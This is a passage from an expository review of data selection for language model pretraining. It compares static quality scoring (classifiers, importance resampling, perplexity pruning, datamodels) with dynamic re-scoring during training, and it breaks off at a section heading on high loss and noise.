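# Static and Dynamic Data Selection in Language Model Pretraining: Does the Value of Training Data Change as a Model Learns?

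## What does it mean for a training example to have value?

In data selection, developers decide what text a language model will learn from. They begin with far more text than they can use, most of it from the web. Usually they score every document once, before training starts, and keep the ones that score well. Some researchers instead re-score documents during training, because a document that helps a model early on may be useless later, when the model has already learnt what the document contains. Re-scoring takes computing time, so it is worthwhile only if the value of documents changes during training in a way that alters which ones are selected.

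### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives about 10.8.

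A model's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Small models have millions of them, and large models have hundreds of billions or more. Training changes the parameters in small steps. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a gradient step moves all the parameters a short distance, set by the learning rate, in the opposite direction. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch, or group, of text sequences, and an optimizer computes the step from that average. AdamW, the most common optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with small gradients still move. Developers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint.

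*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a small run that trains on 20 billion tokens in 38,147 AdamW updates, with 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. Under its learning-rate schedule, the rate rises for the first 200 updates (the warmup), stays at its peak until update 30,518, and falls to a tenth of the peak over the remaining 7,629 (the decay). *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of schedule for 7.1 trillion tokens, in batches of 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which works out to about 420,000 updates. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens.

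Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) work from a version of 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered corpus from the same archive, keeps about 3.8 trillion.

### Static selection, planned schedules and dynamic selection

In static selection, developers score each document once before training and keep the scores fixed. A selector, which is a procedure or small model, ranks the available documents, called the candidate pool. The selector is often a quality classifier that estimates how closely a page resembles text the developers already trust. The developers then keep the documents that score above a threshold.

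Developers also set the data mixture, the shares of text that come from web pages, code, mathematics and other sources. Under a planned schedule, the mixture changes during training in a way that developers fix in advance, regardless of what the model learns. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phase after ordinary pretraining in which the developers gave half of the sampling weight to the earlier mixture and half to a new curated corpus, and kept that split for 1.26 trillion tokens. This is an example of mid-training, a late phase that uses a smaller, curated mixture and often takes place during learning-rate decay.

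Dynamic (or adaptive) selection re-scores or re-weights the data during training, using signals from the model itself. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes the usual form, in which the selector scores a buffer of candidate sequences with the current parameters at each step and passes on only a fraction for the update. The *DAiSy* selector (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) uses a buffer that holds 2 to 64 times as much text as the batch needs, and the model trains on the highest-ranked text.

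### Value depends on the circumstances

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) argued in *What is your data worth?* that a data point has value only relative to a learning algorithm, a measure of performance and the rest of the training data. Value is therefore not a property of the document alone, as its length is. For example, a patient's record might matter a good deal for predicting who develops heart disease and much less for predicting the age at which they do.

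Ghorbani and Zou had in mind a fixed dataset and a finished model, but in pretraining, value also depends on when the model sees the data. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) define conditional data value as the change in a metric that results from a change in the data, given the checkpoint, the mixture and the remaining training budget. So a claim that a document is valuable is incomplete unless it specifies the model's current parameters, the target set (the held-out text or tasks on which improvement counts), the other data in the run, and how much training remains.

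The choice of target set is partly subjective. Fan and Jaggi ran their selector once with questions from five reasoning benchmarks as the target and once with educational web pages, and neither is the one correct choice. A document's score under one target predicts its score under another only if similar text is useful for both targets.

The budget can matter just as much. Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes, for varying lengths of time, on a sample of 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions beat the raw sample and showed no sign of falling behind. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample beat all five once training went on long enough. The documents a filter removes can therefore hurt a small model but help a large one on a long run. Part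 of the reversal is due to scarcity, though, because the strictest filter left only about 2% of the sample, or some 14 million tokens, which a long run repeats hundreds of times.

### The one-step value

All of this becomes more exact for a single training step. Write θ for the current parameters, L(θ) for the loss on the target set and ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on an example x. A step on x moves the parameters by −η P ∇ℓ(x; θ). Here η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the example's gradient, and P is the rescaling that the optimizer applies; under plain gradient descent there is no rescaling and P drops out. When the move is small, the target loss changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the move, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Flip the sign, to count a fall in loss as a gain, and the result is

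**drop in target loss ≈ η ⟨ P ∇L(θ), ∇ℓ(x; θ) ⟩**

This is the one-step value of x at the current checkpoint. AdamW's P rescales each parameter separately, so it can multiply either gradient without changing the result. The value is high when both gradients are large and point the same way. It is zero when they are at right angles, as when x changes only parameters that don't affect the target loss. It can also be negative, which means a step on x increases the target loss.

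Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the formula for plain gradient descent and noted that it should hold for other optimizers as long as the steps are small. They tested it on a network with 240,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, and the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. The network is tiny by present standards, and they had picked low learning rates, but the result shows that the approximation can be very good one step ahead.

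### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and the target loss is ½(a − 4)² + ½(b − 1)², which is zero at a = 4, b = 1. Of the two training examples, example A has the loss ½(a − 4)², so a step on it changes only a. Example B has the loss ½(b − 1)², so a step on it changes only b. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, the formula gives A a value of 0.1 × (a − 4)² and B a value of 0.1 × (b − 1)².

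| Parameters (a, b) | Value of A | Value of B | Worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.1 | A |
| (3.8, 0) | 0.004 | 0.1 | B |
| (3.6, 0.9) | 0.016 | 0.001 | A |

The formula is slightly generous: a real step on A from (0, 0) lowers the loss by 1.52, not 1.6.

The second row shows roughly the model's state after 28 steps on A alone. A now has almost no value and B's value is unchanged, so B is worth more than A. The third row shows the state after about 22 steps on each example. Both values have dropped to a hundredth of what they were, but A is still worth sixteen times as much as B.

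Scoring the two examples once, at (0, 0), would put A first. That order is still right in the third row, even though both scores are now a hundred times too high, but it is wrong in the second row. Selection uses only the order of the candidates, so only a change in order counts against a static score. The value of examples should generally fall as any model's loss levels off, and this is not a reason to re-score them. Even a change in order matters only if it moves a document across the cutoff between what the developers keep and what they discard.

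Dynamic selectors also use scores to rank candidates against each other. Wang and colleagues drop any term that is the same for all candidates at a given step, since it cannot affect the ranking. Fan and Jaggi found that the scale of the raw values drifts during training, and that outliers are so extreme that a single document can account for about 15% of the variance at a step, so they fit their selector to ranks instead.

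Rank correlation is the natural statistic for comparing scores from two checkpoints. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items. A change in the overall level of the scores does not affect it. However, noise in either set pulls it towards zero, so a low correlation may reflect poor measurement rather than a real change in which examples help the model most.

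The choice of training data helps cause the flip. If a developer picks A because it scores higher and keeps picking it, training on A lowers its value. A selector that re-scored both at every step would switch to B after fourteen steps on A and alternate between the two from then on.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a batch. If the first batch contains two copies of A and their steps are added together, the loss falls by 2.88, with the first copy accounting for 1.52 and the second for only 1.36. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a penalty from each candidate's score. The penalty grows with the overlap between the candidate's update and the updates of the candidates already in the batch.

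### One step and the finished model

The one-step value measures how an example affects the model immediately after the step. Developers care about the model at the end of the run, and the example's effect on that model can be very different.

When the two-parameter model trains on A for 29 steps, the first step lowers the target loss by 1.52 and the last by about 0.004. Removing either step raises the finished model's target loss by only about 0.004, because 28 steps on A remain either way. The two steps therefore have the same value to the finished model, even though the first lowers the loss hundreds of times more during training.

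Influence is the general term for the estimated effect of a training example on a stated outcome, usually the loss on a target set. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) measure how the final loss would change if an example were left out of the one step that used it and everything else were replayed in the same order. In their approximation, each later step multiplies the example's effect on the parameters by a factor that depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. (In the two-parameter model, this factor is 0.9 for each later step on A.) They give the example of a document on quantum computing that appears early in training. Its influence on the final model shrinks if many similar documents follow, because the model would have learned much the same things from them, but it keeps more of its influence if few other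 documents cover the subject.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers both notions with a single score, a candidate's effect K steps later. When K is zero, this is the one-step value, and when K equals the number of remaining steps, it is the effect on the finished model. A longer horizon includes more of the consequences, but approximation errors accumulate with each step, and faster at high learning rates. Accuracy also depends on which optimizer the formula assumes. For GPT-2, a small language model, at the highest of three learning rates, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.37 when the formula assumed plain gradient descent and 0.73 when it assumed AdamW, the optimizer actually used. For a model with a billion parameters, the AdamW formula's correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested but only 0.28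 at the highest.

These errors are a fair reason to select on short horizons. In four selection tests, scores from horizons of 2 to 10 steps did at least as well as scores from a complete run. But two of the tests used small image classifiers and the other two fine-tuned an existing model, so it is still unclear whether short horizons are good enough over hundreds of thousands of pretraining steps.

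### Where the change comes from

In the two-parameter model, an example's value changes only because of what the model has already learnt. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a small network that learns the features of animals and plants, starting with broad categories. While the network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow". A general decline in value could not turn a helpful example into a harmful one. They confirmed the pattern by retraining without particular examples, though a two-layer network trained on an artificial dataset is very different from a language model.

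An example's value also depends on when it arrives in the training schedule. The learning rate multiplies the whole one-step formula, so halving it halves every example's one-step value without changing the ranking. The effect on the finished model is more complicated, because later updates can weaken the effects of earlier ones. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) found in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* that finished models do better on batches from some points in training than from others, even when all the batches come from the same distribution.

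A token's value also depends on how many times the model has already trained on it. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. They compared each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text to work out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. In its second epoch, or full pass through the data, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After that the value fell, at a speed that depended on the length of the run. In runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth half a fresh one after four or five epochs; at 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten. In the shortest runs, with 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats had fallen to zero or below after eight epochs.

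If every document repeats equally often and loses value at the same rate, repetition lowers their value without changing their ranking. But Chai and Xiong also found that more predictable text loses value faster than less predictable text. Enough repetition could therefore change the ranking of sources in a mixture by value, even if the developers ranked them well at first.

Developers know the learning-rate schedule before a run begins, and usually the number of repetitions too, so they can plan the data schedule around both. What the model has learnt is harder to know in advance, and this is the strongest argument for dynamic selection. Isolating the effect of what the model has learnt takes care, because in an ordinary run the learning rate falls and repeats accumulate at the same time. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports experiments that hold the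 learning rate constant after warmup, because checkpoints at different repetition counts would not be directly comparable if the rate decayed.

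## How do static quality scores work, and what do they assume?

Most developers use static selection, usually in two steps. They first filter pages with simple rules. The rules behind RefinedWeb, a public web corpus, remove pages that are not in English, are repetitive, or hardly use common English words such as "the" and "with". When Mohri and colleagues applied a reproduction of these rules to a sample of Common Crawl, 13% of the text remained. In the second step, a learned selector scores the remaining documents. The main selectors base their scores on different kinds of evidence that a document is worth training on.

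### Classifiers trained on judged or reference text

FineWeb-Edu is a corpus of educational web pages selected from FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of rule-filtered Common Crawl text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model, to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Scoring all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they trained a smaller model on 410,000 of the scores. It uses an embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression to predict the score from that list. The developers kept every page with a rounded score of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. On the 50,000 scored pages held out from training, the smaller model had an F1 score of 82%, a measure that accounts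 for both pages wrongly rejected and pages wrongly kept.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, a testbed in which researchers filter the same pool of web text and train models on the result with a fixed recipe. Its own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, was filtered with a classifier that learns, without scores, to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples came from OpenHermes, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier looks only at words and pairs of words, but it did better than the more elaborate ones tested. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens, scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, depending on the filtering model. Human judgments of quality were of little help in finding good text.

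What does such a classifier's score measure? Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked this out for a classifier that sees equal numbers of documents from a reference set and from the candidate pool. Write p_ref(x) and p_pool(x) for the probability of document x in each. An ideal classifier gives x the score

**s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))**

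This score rises with the ratio p_ref(x) / p_pool(x), so the highest-scoring documents are those much more common in the reference set than in the pool. They are not necessarily typical of the reference set.

### Pairwise quality ratings

QuRating, which Wettig and colleagues published in 2024, starts from comparisons. A judge reads two texts and picks the better one, and, as Wang and colleagues describe the method, a model learns a single rating for each document from many such choices. The standard way to get from choices to ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the judge prefers A to B with probability

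**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))**

where s_A and s_B are the ratings. Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means finding the ratings that make the observed choices most probable. QuRating's developers got better models when they balanced the ratings against diversity, so the highest-rated documents alone are apparently not the best training set.

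### Importance resampling

Importance resampling makes the selected text match a target distribution. The best-known version is DSIR (Data Selection with Importance Resampling), published by Xie and colleagues in 2023. It describes each document by its n-grams, which are short runs of words, and estimates how probable those n-grams are in the target text and in the pool. With z for the n-gram features of document x, the document's weight is

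**w(x) = p_target(z) / p_pool(z)**

DSIR then draws documents at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Documents appear in the pool in proportion to p_pool, so the weighting cancels p_pool and leaves p_target. If the estimates are good, the selected text has the same mix of n-grams as the target.

The weight is the same kind of ratio that a classifier ranks by, but drawing in proportion to a ratio and cutting off at a threshold give very different training sets. Take an invented pool with three kinds of text, and a reference set that contains some of each:

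| | Shop pages | Forum answers | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Share of the reference set | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Ratio | 0.11 | 5 | 45 |
| Share after resampling | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Share in the classifier's top 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Share in the classifier's top 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Resampling reproduces the mix of text in the reference set. The text selected by the classifier resembles the reference set less as the threshold gets stricter, and at 1% it excludes the kind of forum answers that make up almost half of the reference set.

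### Perplexity pruning

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the next-token loss. It is 2 if a model gives each actual token a probability of one half, and 100 if the probability is one in a hundred. In perplexity pruning, developers run a small reference model on every document once and keep the documents whose perplexity falls in a chosen range. One of the filters Li and colleagues compared keeps documents with low perplexity. The method is static because the reference model is separate from the model being trained and never changes.

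Perplexity is an ambiguous measure of quality. Boilerplate and clear, ordinary prose are both very predictable, so both get low perplexity, while high perplexity can come from garbled text or from text full of unfamiliar facts. Even so, the method is hard to beat for the compute it uses. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a comparison in which pruning by perplexity worked better than more complicated techniques, including one based on memorization.

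### Datamodels fitted on a proxy model

All of these scores rest on an idea of what good text looks like. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, tried to estimate directly which examples lower the loss on a target task. Their tool is the datamodel, a function that predicts a trained model's loss from the list of examples in its training set. They use the simplest kind, a sum:

**predicted target loss for training set S = sum of τ_i over the examples i in S**

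The number τ_i is the estimated effect of including example i, and a negative value means the example helps. The method averages τ_i over samples of the target task and selects the k examples with the lowest averages.

Fitting τ directly would require training many models on random subsets. Engstrom and colleagues instead estimated it from the gradients of four 125-million-parameter proxy models, for a pool of 217 million text slices of 1,024 tokens each. They then selected text using three target tasks (reading comprehension, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage) and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it. Its average score over 15 benchmarks matched that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on randomly chosen text with twice the compute.

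The selected text often looks poor. One of the top choices for the reading-comprehension task was an advertisement for leather sofas that includes a question for the reader. Text that a classifier or DSIR chose for its similarity to Wikipedia, books and other trusted sources did no better than random text. Aiming both methods at the three target tasks didn't help either.

That seems to conflict with the large gains from classifiers in DCLM, but the data pools were different. Engstrom and colleagues selected from C4, a web corpus already cleaned with simple rules, so a classifier may have had less noise to remove. The classifiers were also trained on different good examples, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters.

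### The case for scoring once

Static scoring takes one pass over the pool. Applying the FineWeb-Edu selector to all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues estimate that a single training run for a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens takes about 7,300. Anyone who later trains on FineWeb-Edu can use the selected data without repeating the scoring.

Filtering data with static quality scores can produce large gains. The FineWeb developers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens using DCLM-Baseline and reached 64% on MMLU. This was 6.6 percentage points above the previous best model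 with open training data, with 40% less compute. Any adaptive selector has to improve on results like these after accounting for the compute it uses for scoring.

Datamodels take much more computation than most static scores. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) estimate that scoring a pool of 160 billion tokens with one 125-million-parameter proxy takes 4.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, six times as many as training their 760-million-parameter model. The same scoring would add only about 5% to the computation for a compute-optimal training run with 8 billion parameters, or a little over 20% with four proxies. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the results of most of this computation can be stored and reused, so the computation per run falls if many runs draw on the same pool.

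### One ranking for the whole run

Wang and colleagues, who developed a competing dynamic method, argue that static filters assume a document's usefulness stays constant as the model changes. Static selection can rely on a weaker assumption, that changes in usefulness don't move documents across the cutoff. A fixed score can also reflect a document's total contribution over a training run, so a document that helps only at the start may still be worth including. The only disadvantage is that developers can't drop it once it stops helping.

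Datamodels seem well suited to this because they are defined to predict the finished model's loss. But DsDm takes its gradients from proxy models that have already finished training, so it may undervalue documents that matter mostly early in training. The sum also gives each example the same effect regardless of what else is in the training set, which is clearly wrong for near-duplicates.

The best evidence that rankings are stable comes from comparing models of different sizes. Li and colleagues tested ten ways of building a dataset with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results for the smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with those for the largest, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion parameters. (These are ordinary correlations of the scores, not rank correlations.)

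Khaddaj and colleagues compared ten training sets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and selection methods such as DSIR and DsDm produced the other four. They trained models of several sizes on each set and measured the loss on six test sets. The training sets that gave lower losses at 57 million parameters generally also did so at 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. On some tests the small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still tracked those of the large models. The agreement weakened at 40 million parameters, but only on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

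Small models were also useful for selecting data. Khaddaj and colleagues used DsDm to choose data for the 760-million-parameter model, and proxies of every size they tried, down to 125 million parameters, worked much better than random selection. The benefit began to shrink only when the proxy's training used about a quarter of the large model's compute.

This evidence doesn't show that a ranking stays the same throughout training, because each comparison is between finished models, whose final loss reflects the whole run. For example, textbooks might help most in the first half of training and forum answers in the second, for both small and large models. The same training set would then produce the best finished model at both sizes, but a fixed ranking of the two sources would be wrong for half of each run.

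A small model differs from an early checkpoint of a large one, even though both predict text badly. The small model has been through its whole learning-rate schedule and may have little capacity left, whereas the large model at an early checkpoint has a high learning rate and plenty of room to learn. Agreement over ten training sets is also a fairly easy test, because Wikipedia and a general web crawl differ far more than two web pages on either side of a cutoff. Static selection depends on ranking those pages correctly.

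### Where classifier scores and usefulness part ways

A score can also be a poor guide at every checkpoint. The survey cites a 2021 study by Gao, which found that aggressive filtering made GPT-like models worse on a wide range of tasks because the filter's quality score was a poor measure of what the tasks required.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on the ARC-Easy benchmark. But with a classifier that used mathematical web pages as its reference set, the strictest selection lowered accuracy again.

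The loss on the reference set itself, however, fell at first and then rose as the selection got stricter, for every reference set except ARC-Easy's own questions. For two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Something similar happens to the forum answers in the invented pool above. When Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set into tenths by classifier score, stricter selection kept improving predictions for the top tenth and made them much worse for the bottom tenth.

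Removing the bottom tenth seems to improve benchmark results. One test used a reference set large enough to train on without repeats. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the top 1% of the pool, ranked by a classifier that used the same reference set, reached 53.8%. Importance resampling gave a lower loss on the reference set than the classifier did. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, importance resampling also gave lower benchmark accuracy.

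The classifier is good at finding text that helps with common benchmarks, but that doesn't make it a measure of quality in general. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test. If one dataset is better to learn from than another, a model trained on the better one should also do well at predicting the worse one. This mostly held when they lowered quality artificially by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not when they judged quality by classifier scores.

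FineWeb-Edu shows a similar trade-off. Models trained on it predict Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb, but predict Reddit, Twitter and the general web worse. Re-scoring the data with the same classifier during training would produce the same scores, because they don't depend on the model being trained. The remedy is to use a different target set or loosen the threshold.

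### Repetition and the training budget

Strict filters leave too little text to train the largest models without repetition. At the usual compute-optimal rate of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, which is more than five passes through DCLM-Baseline or about fifteen through FineWeb-Edu. Each pass over a document adds less than the one before. If a document that passed the filter starts out twice as useful as one that failed, then once repetition has halved its value, training on the rejected document for the first time would help just as much.

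Mohri and colleagues describe two earlier papers that support looser filtering in some cases. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating the same text brought diminishing returns after about four epochs, and that adding code and loosening a perplexity filter helped when text was scarce. They still recommended filtering noisy datasets. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues argued that the right threshold depends on the compute budget, with larger budgets calling for less aggressive filtering. Their evidence came from models that combine images and text.

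Mohri and colleagues removed the filter and got a lower average loss on three text collections than with filtered text. One of those collections was FineWeb-Edu, the kind of text that quality filters favour. The scarcity of filtered text explains only part of this result. When they increased the amount of text kept by the strictest filter from 14 million tokens to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb rules had kept, the unfiltered pool still gave a lower loss with a large enough model and a long enough run.

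They also added deliberately bad text to the pool, including new web documents with their words in random order. A model with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of this scrambled text. A model with 330 million parameters did better with it than without it after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the scrambled documents outnumbered the originals eight to one. By then, a model trained only on the original pool had seen each document about sixteen times, and even a scrambled new document apparently helped more than another repeat.

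Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. Mohri and colleagues measured how long a model with a billion parameters had to train on unfiltered text to beat the best result it could get on text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, however long it trained on the filtered text. It took about one epoch with a pool of 670 million tokens, three with 2 billion, and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs, and a model with 80 million parameters never caught up on the largest pool.

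Khaddaj and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared small and large models at a fixed, fairly low number of tokens per parameter. The DCLM testbed also supplies a pool about 57 times as large as the training budget, so a filter can discard 98% of the text before training has to repeat any of the rest. Rankings on which small and large models agreed under those conditions may reverse when the run is longer or the pool is smaller.

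For the full 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's pool, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They got almost the same figure whether they assumed 600 tokens per parameter or four epochs. But both estimates extrapolate by a factor of 24,000 from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and these small samples hardly capture the greater duplication in larger pools. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important at present budgets.

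Developers can deal with most of this before training starts by keeping the scores and lowering the threshold until enough text is selected. They could also use the scores to order the documents instead of filtering them. Neither option requires any signal from the model being trained.

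## Why would an example's value change during training?

Which documents help a model most could change as it learns. The model may already have learnt a text, or it may have acquired the background it needs to learn from a text that was useless before. It may also learn in stages, so that one example helps the model learn another at one stage and interferes with it at the next. Noise complicates this, because text the model can never learn to predict has a high loss, just like text it has yet to learn.

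### Text the model has already learnt

At each position, a language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If the actual next token has probability p, raising its score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. The rate is 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient of every parameter depends on these rates, so text that the model predicts almost perfectly has a very small gradient. Its one-step value is then close to zero for any target set.

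As in the two-parameter example, this changes the ranking only if the model learns some texts much earlier than others. Otherwise the values shrink together, and AdamW's rescaling cancels much of the shrinkage.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured how unevenly a model learns different tokens. They continued training the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and checked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the held-out tokens, fell markedly for 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. TinyLlama was already pretrained, so a new model would presumably start with low loss on far fewer tokens. Changes in loss should also vary less between whole documents than between single tokens, since most documents contain both easy and hard tokens.

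The rising losses suggest that a model can forget, in which case a text may regain some of its value. A selector that permanently discards whatever the model has learnt could not use that text again. Past influence is also a poor guide to how much weight data should get next because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, data that helped to form an ability may add little afterwards.

If a text loses value because the model learns it, its value should fall as the model's loss on it falls. Text that the model predicts well but that keeps a high value would count against this explanation. If texts whose losses had fallen by the same amount came to be ranked differently by value, that would also count against it, or at least require an additional cause.

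### Material that needs prerequisites

A text can also gain value during training. Suppose a model's answer is the product of two parameters, u and v, and the target loss is ½(uv − 1)². An advanced example has this loss, while a basic example has the loss ½(u − 1)² and trains only u. With plain gradient descent, a step size of 0.1 and both parameters at 0.1, the basic example has a one-step value of 0.009 and the advanced one 0.002. Once u reaches 1, with v still at 0.1, the basic example's value falls to zero and the advanced one's rises to 0.082, about forty times its earlier value. The gradient for v is proportional to u, so the model can hardly learn v while u is small. Real networks multiply the outputs of one layer by the parameters of the next, so something similar could happen in them.

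Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, look for such dependencies in data. They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own data, where training on some of the data improves the model on the rest. To test whether skill A supports skill B, they train one model on B's data alone and another for the same number of steps on an even mixture of A and B. If the mixture gives a lower loss on B, they draw an arrow from A to B. A set of skills is "ordered" if some but not all pairs have arrows.

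One test used LEGO, an artificial task in which the model has to follow a chain of definitions such as "b is the opposite of y". Each position in the chain counts as a skill. A model with 125 million parameters reached a given loss on the third position in 36% fewer steps when it trained equally on the first three positions than when it trained only on the third. In a test with more natural data, replacing three quarters of the Spanish question-writing data with English question writing and question answering in both languages lowered the loss on Spanish question writing by 4.1%.

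The arrows depend heavily on how researchers divide the data. When Chen and colleagues grouped a set of instructions by type, 97% of the possible arrows were present, so the choice of group hardly mattered. When they grouped legal texts by source, only 4% were present. The arrows also don't always match human ideas of what comes first. When a model was learning addition, practice with the tens digit helped it learn the ones digit, although people don't need the tens digit to work out the ones.

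This test shows that two kinds of data work well together, but not that one has to come first. Each run keeps its mixture fixed from start to finish, and the extra data might help just by adding variety. A direct test would measure the value of B's data at two checkpoints, one that has learnt A and one that hasn't.

Chen and colleagues also built a selector, Skill-It, that changes the mixture during training. Write A_ij for the strength of the arrow from skill i to skill j, and L_j for the current loss on skill j. After each round, Skill-It updates the share of data for skill i:

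**new share of i ∝ old share of i × exp(η Σ_j A_ij L_j)**

Here η controls how fast the shares change. A skill gains weight if it supports skills that the model still does badly on, and this effect weakens as the losses on those skills fall. In practice, Skill-It adds up losses from only the last few rounds, because older losses would otherwise outweigh the new ones.

On LEGO, the selector first favoured the second position and later moved towards the harder ones. Average accuracy reached 99.4%, compared with 98.5% for a fixed mixture with equal shares of each skill and 62.9% for random sampling from a deliberately unbalanced dataset. Balancing the skills therefore accounted for most of the gain over random sampling. A curriculum that introduced the skills from easiest to hardest reached only 66.6%, so following an order does not guarantee faster learning.

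Comparing the changing mixture with a fixed version of the same mixture is more informative. On LEGO, the changing mixture gave a lower loss on every skill. On addition, the two did about equally well on average. On Natural Instructions, a large collection of written tasks, the average loss on 12 unseen types of task was 2.540 with the changing mixture and between 2.541 and 2.551 with the fixed ones. Chen and colleagues expected this, because on LEGO the loss on one skill can reach zero while others are still high, whereas on Natural Instructions all the losses fall together. Their largest experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, used a single fixed mixture, so it did not test whether changing the mixture helps.

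Some evidence suggests that larger models acquire abilities in a regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested public checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy threshold on each task. The order of tasks was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in 3 before both.

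Part of this order follows from arithmetic. A model that performs each of two steps correctly 90% of the time gets both right only 81% of the time if the errors are independent, so it passes the threshold later on the composite task even if neither step helps it learn the other. Liu and colleagues also did not change the training data, so their results don't show that advanced data would have been less useful earlier. And if different models learn in much the same order, developers could plan for it without re-scoring examples.

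The prerequisite account predicts that the value of some examples rises before it falls, which would change the ranking. The account would lose support if advanced text were just as valuable before the model learnt the basics as afterwards.

### High loss and noise

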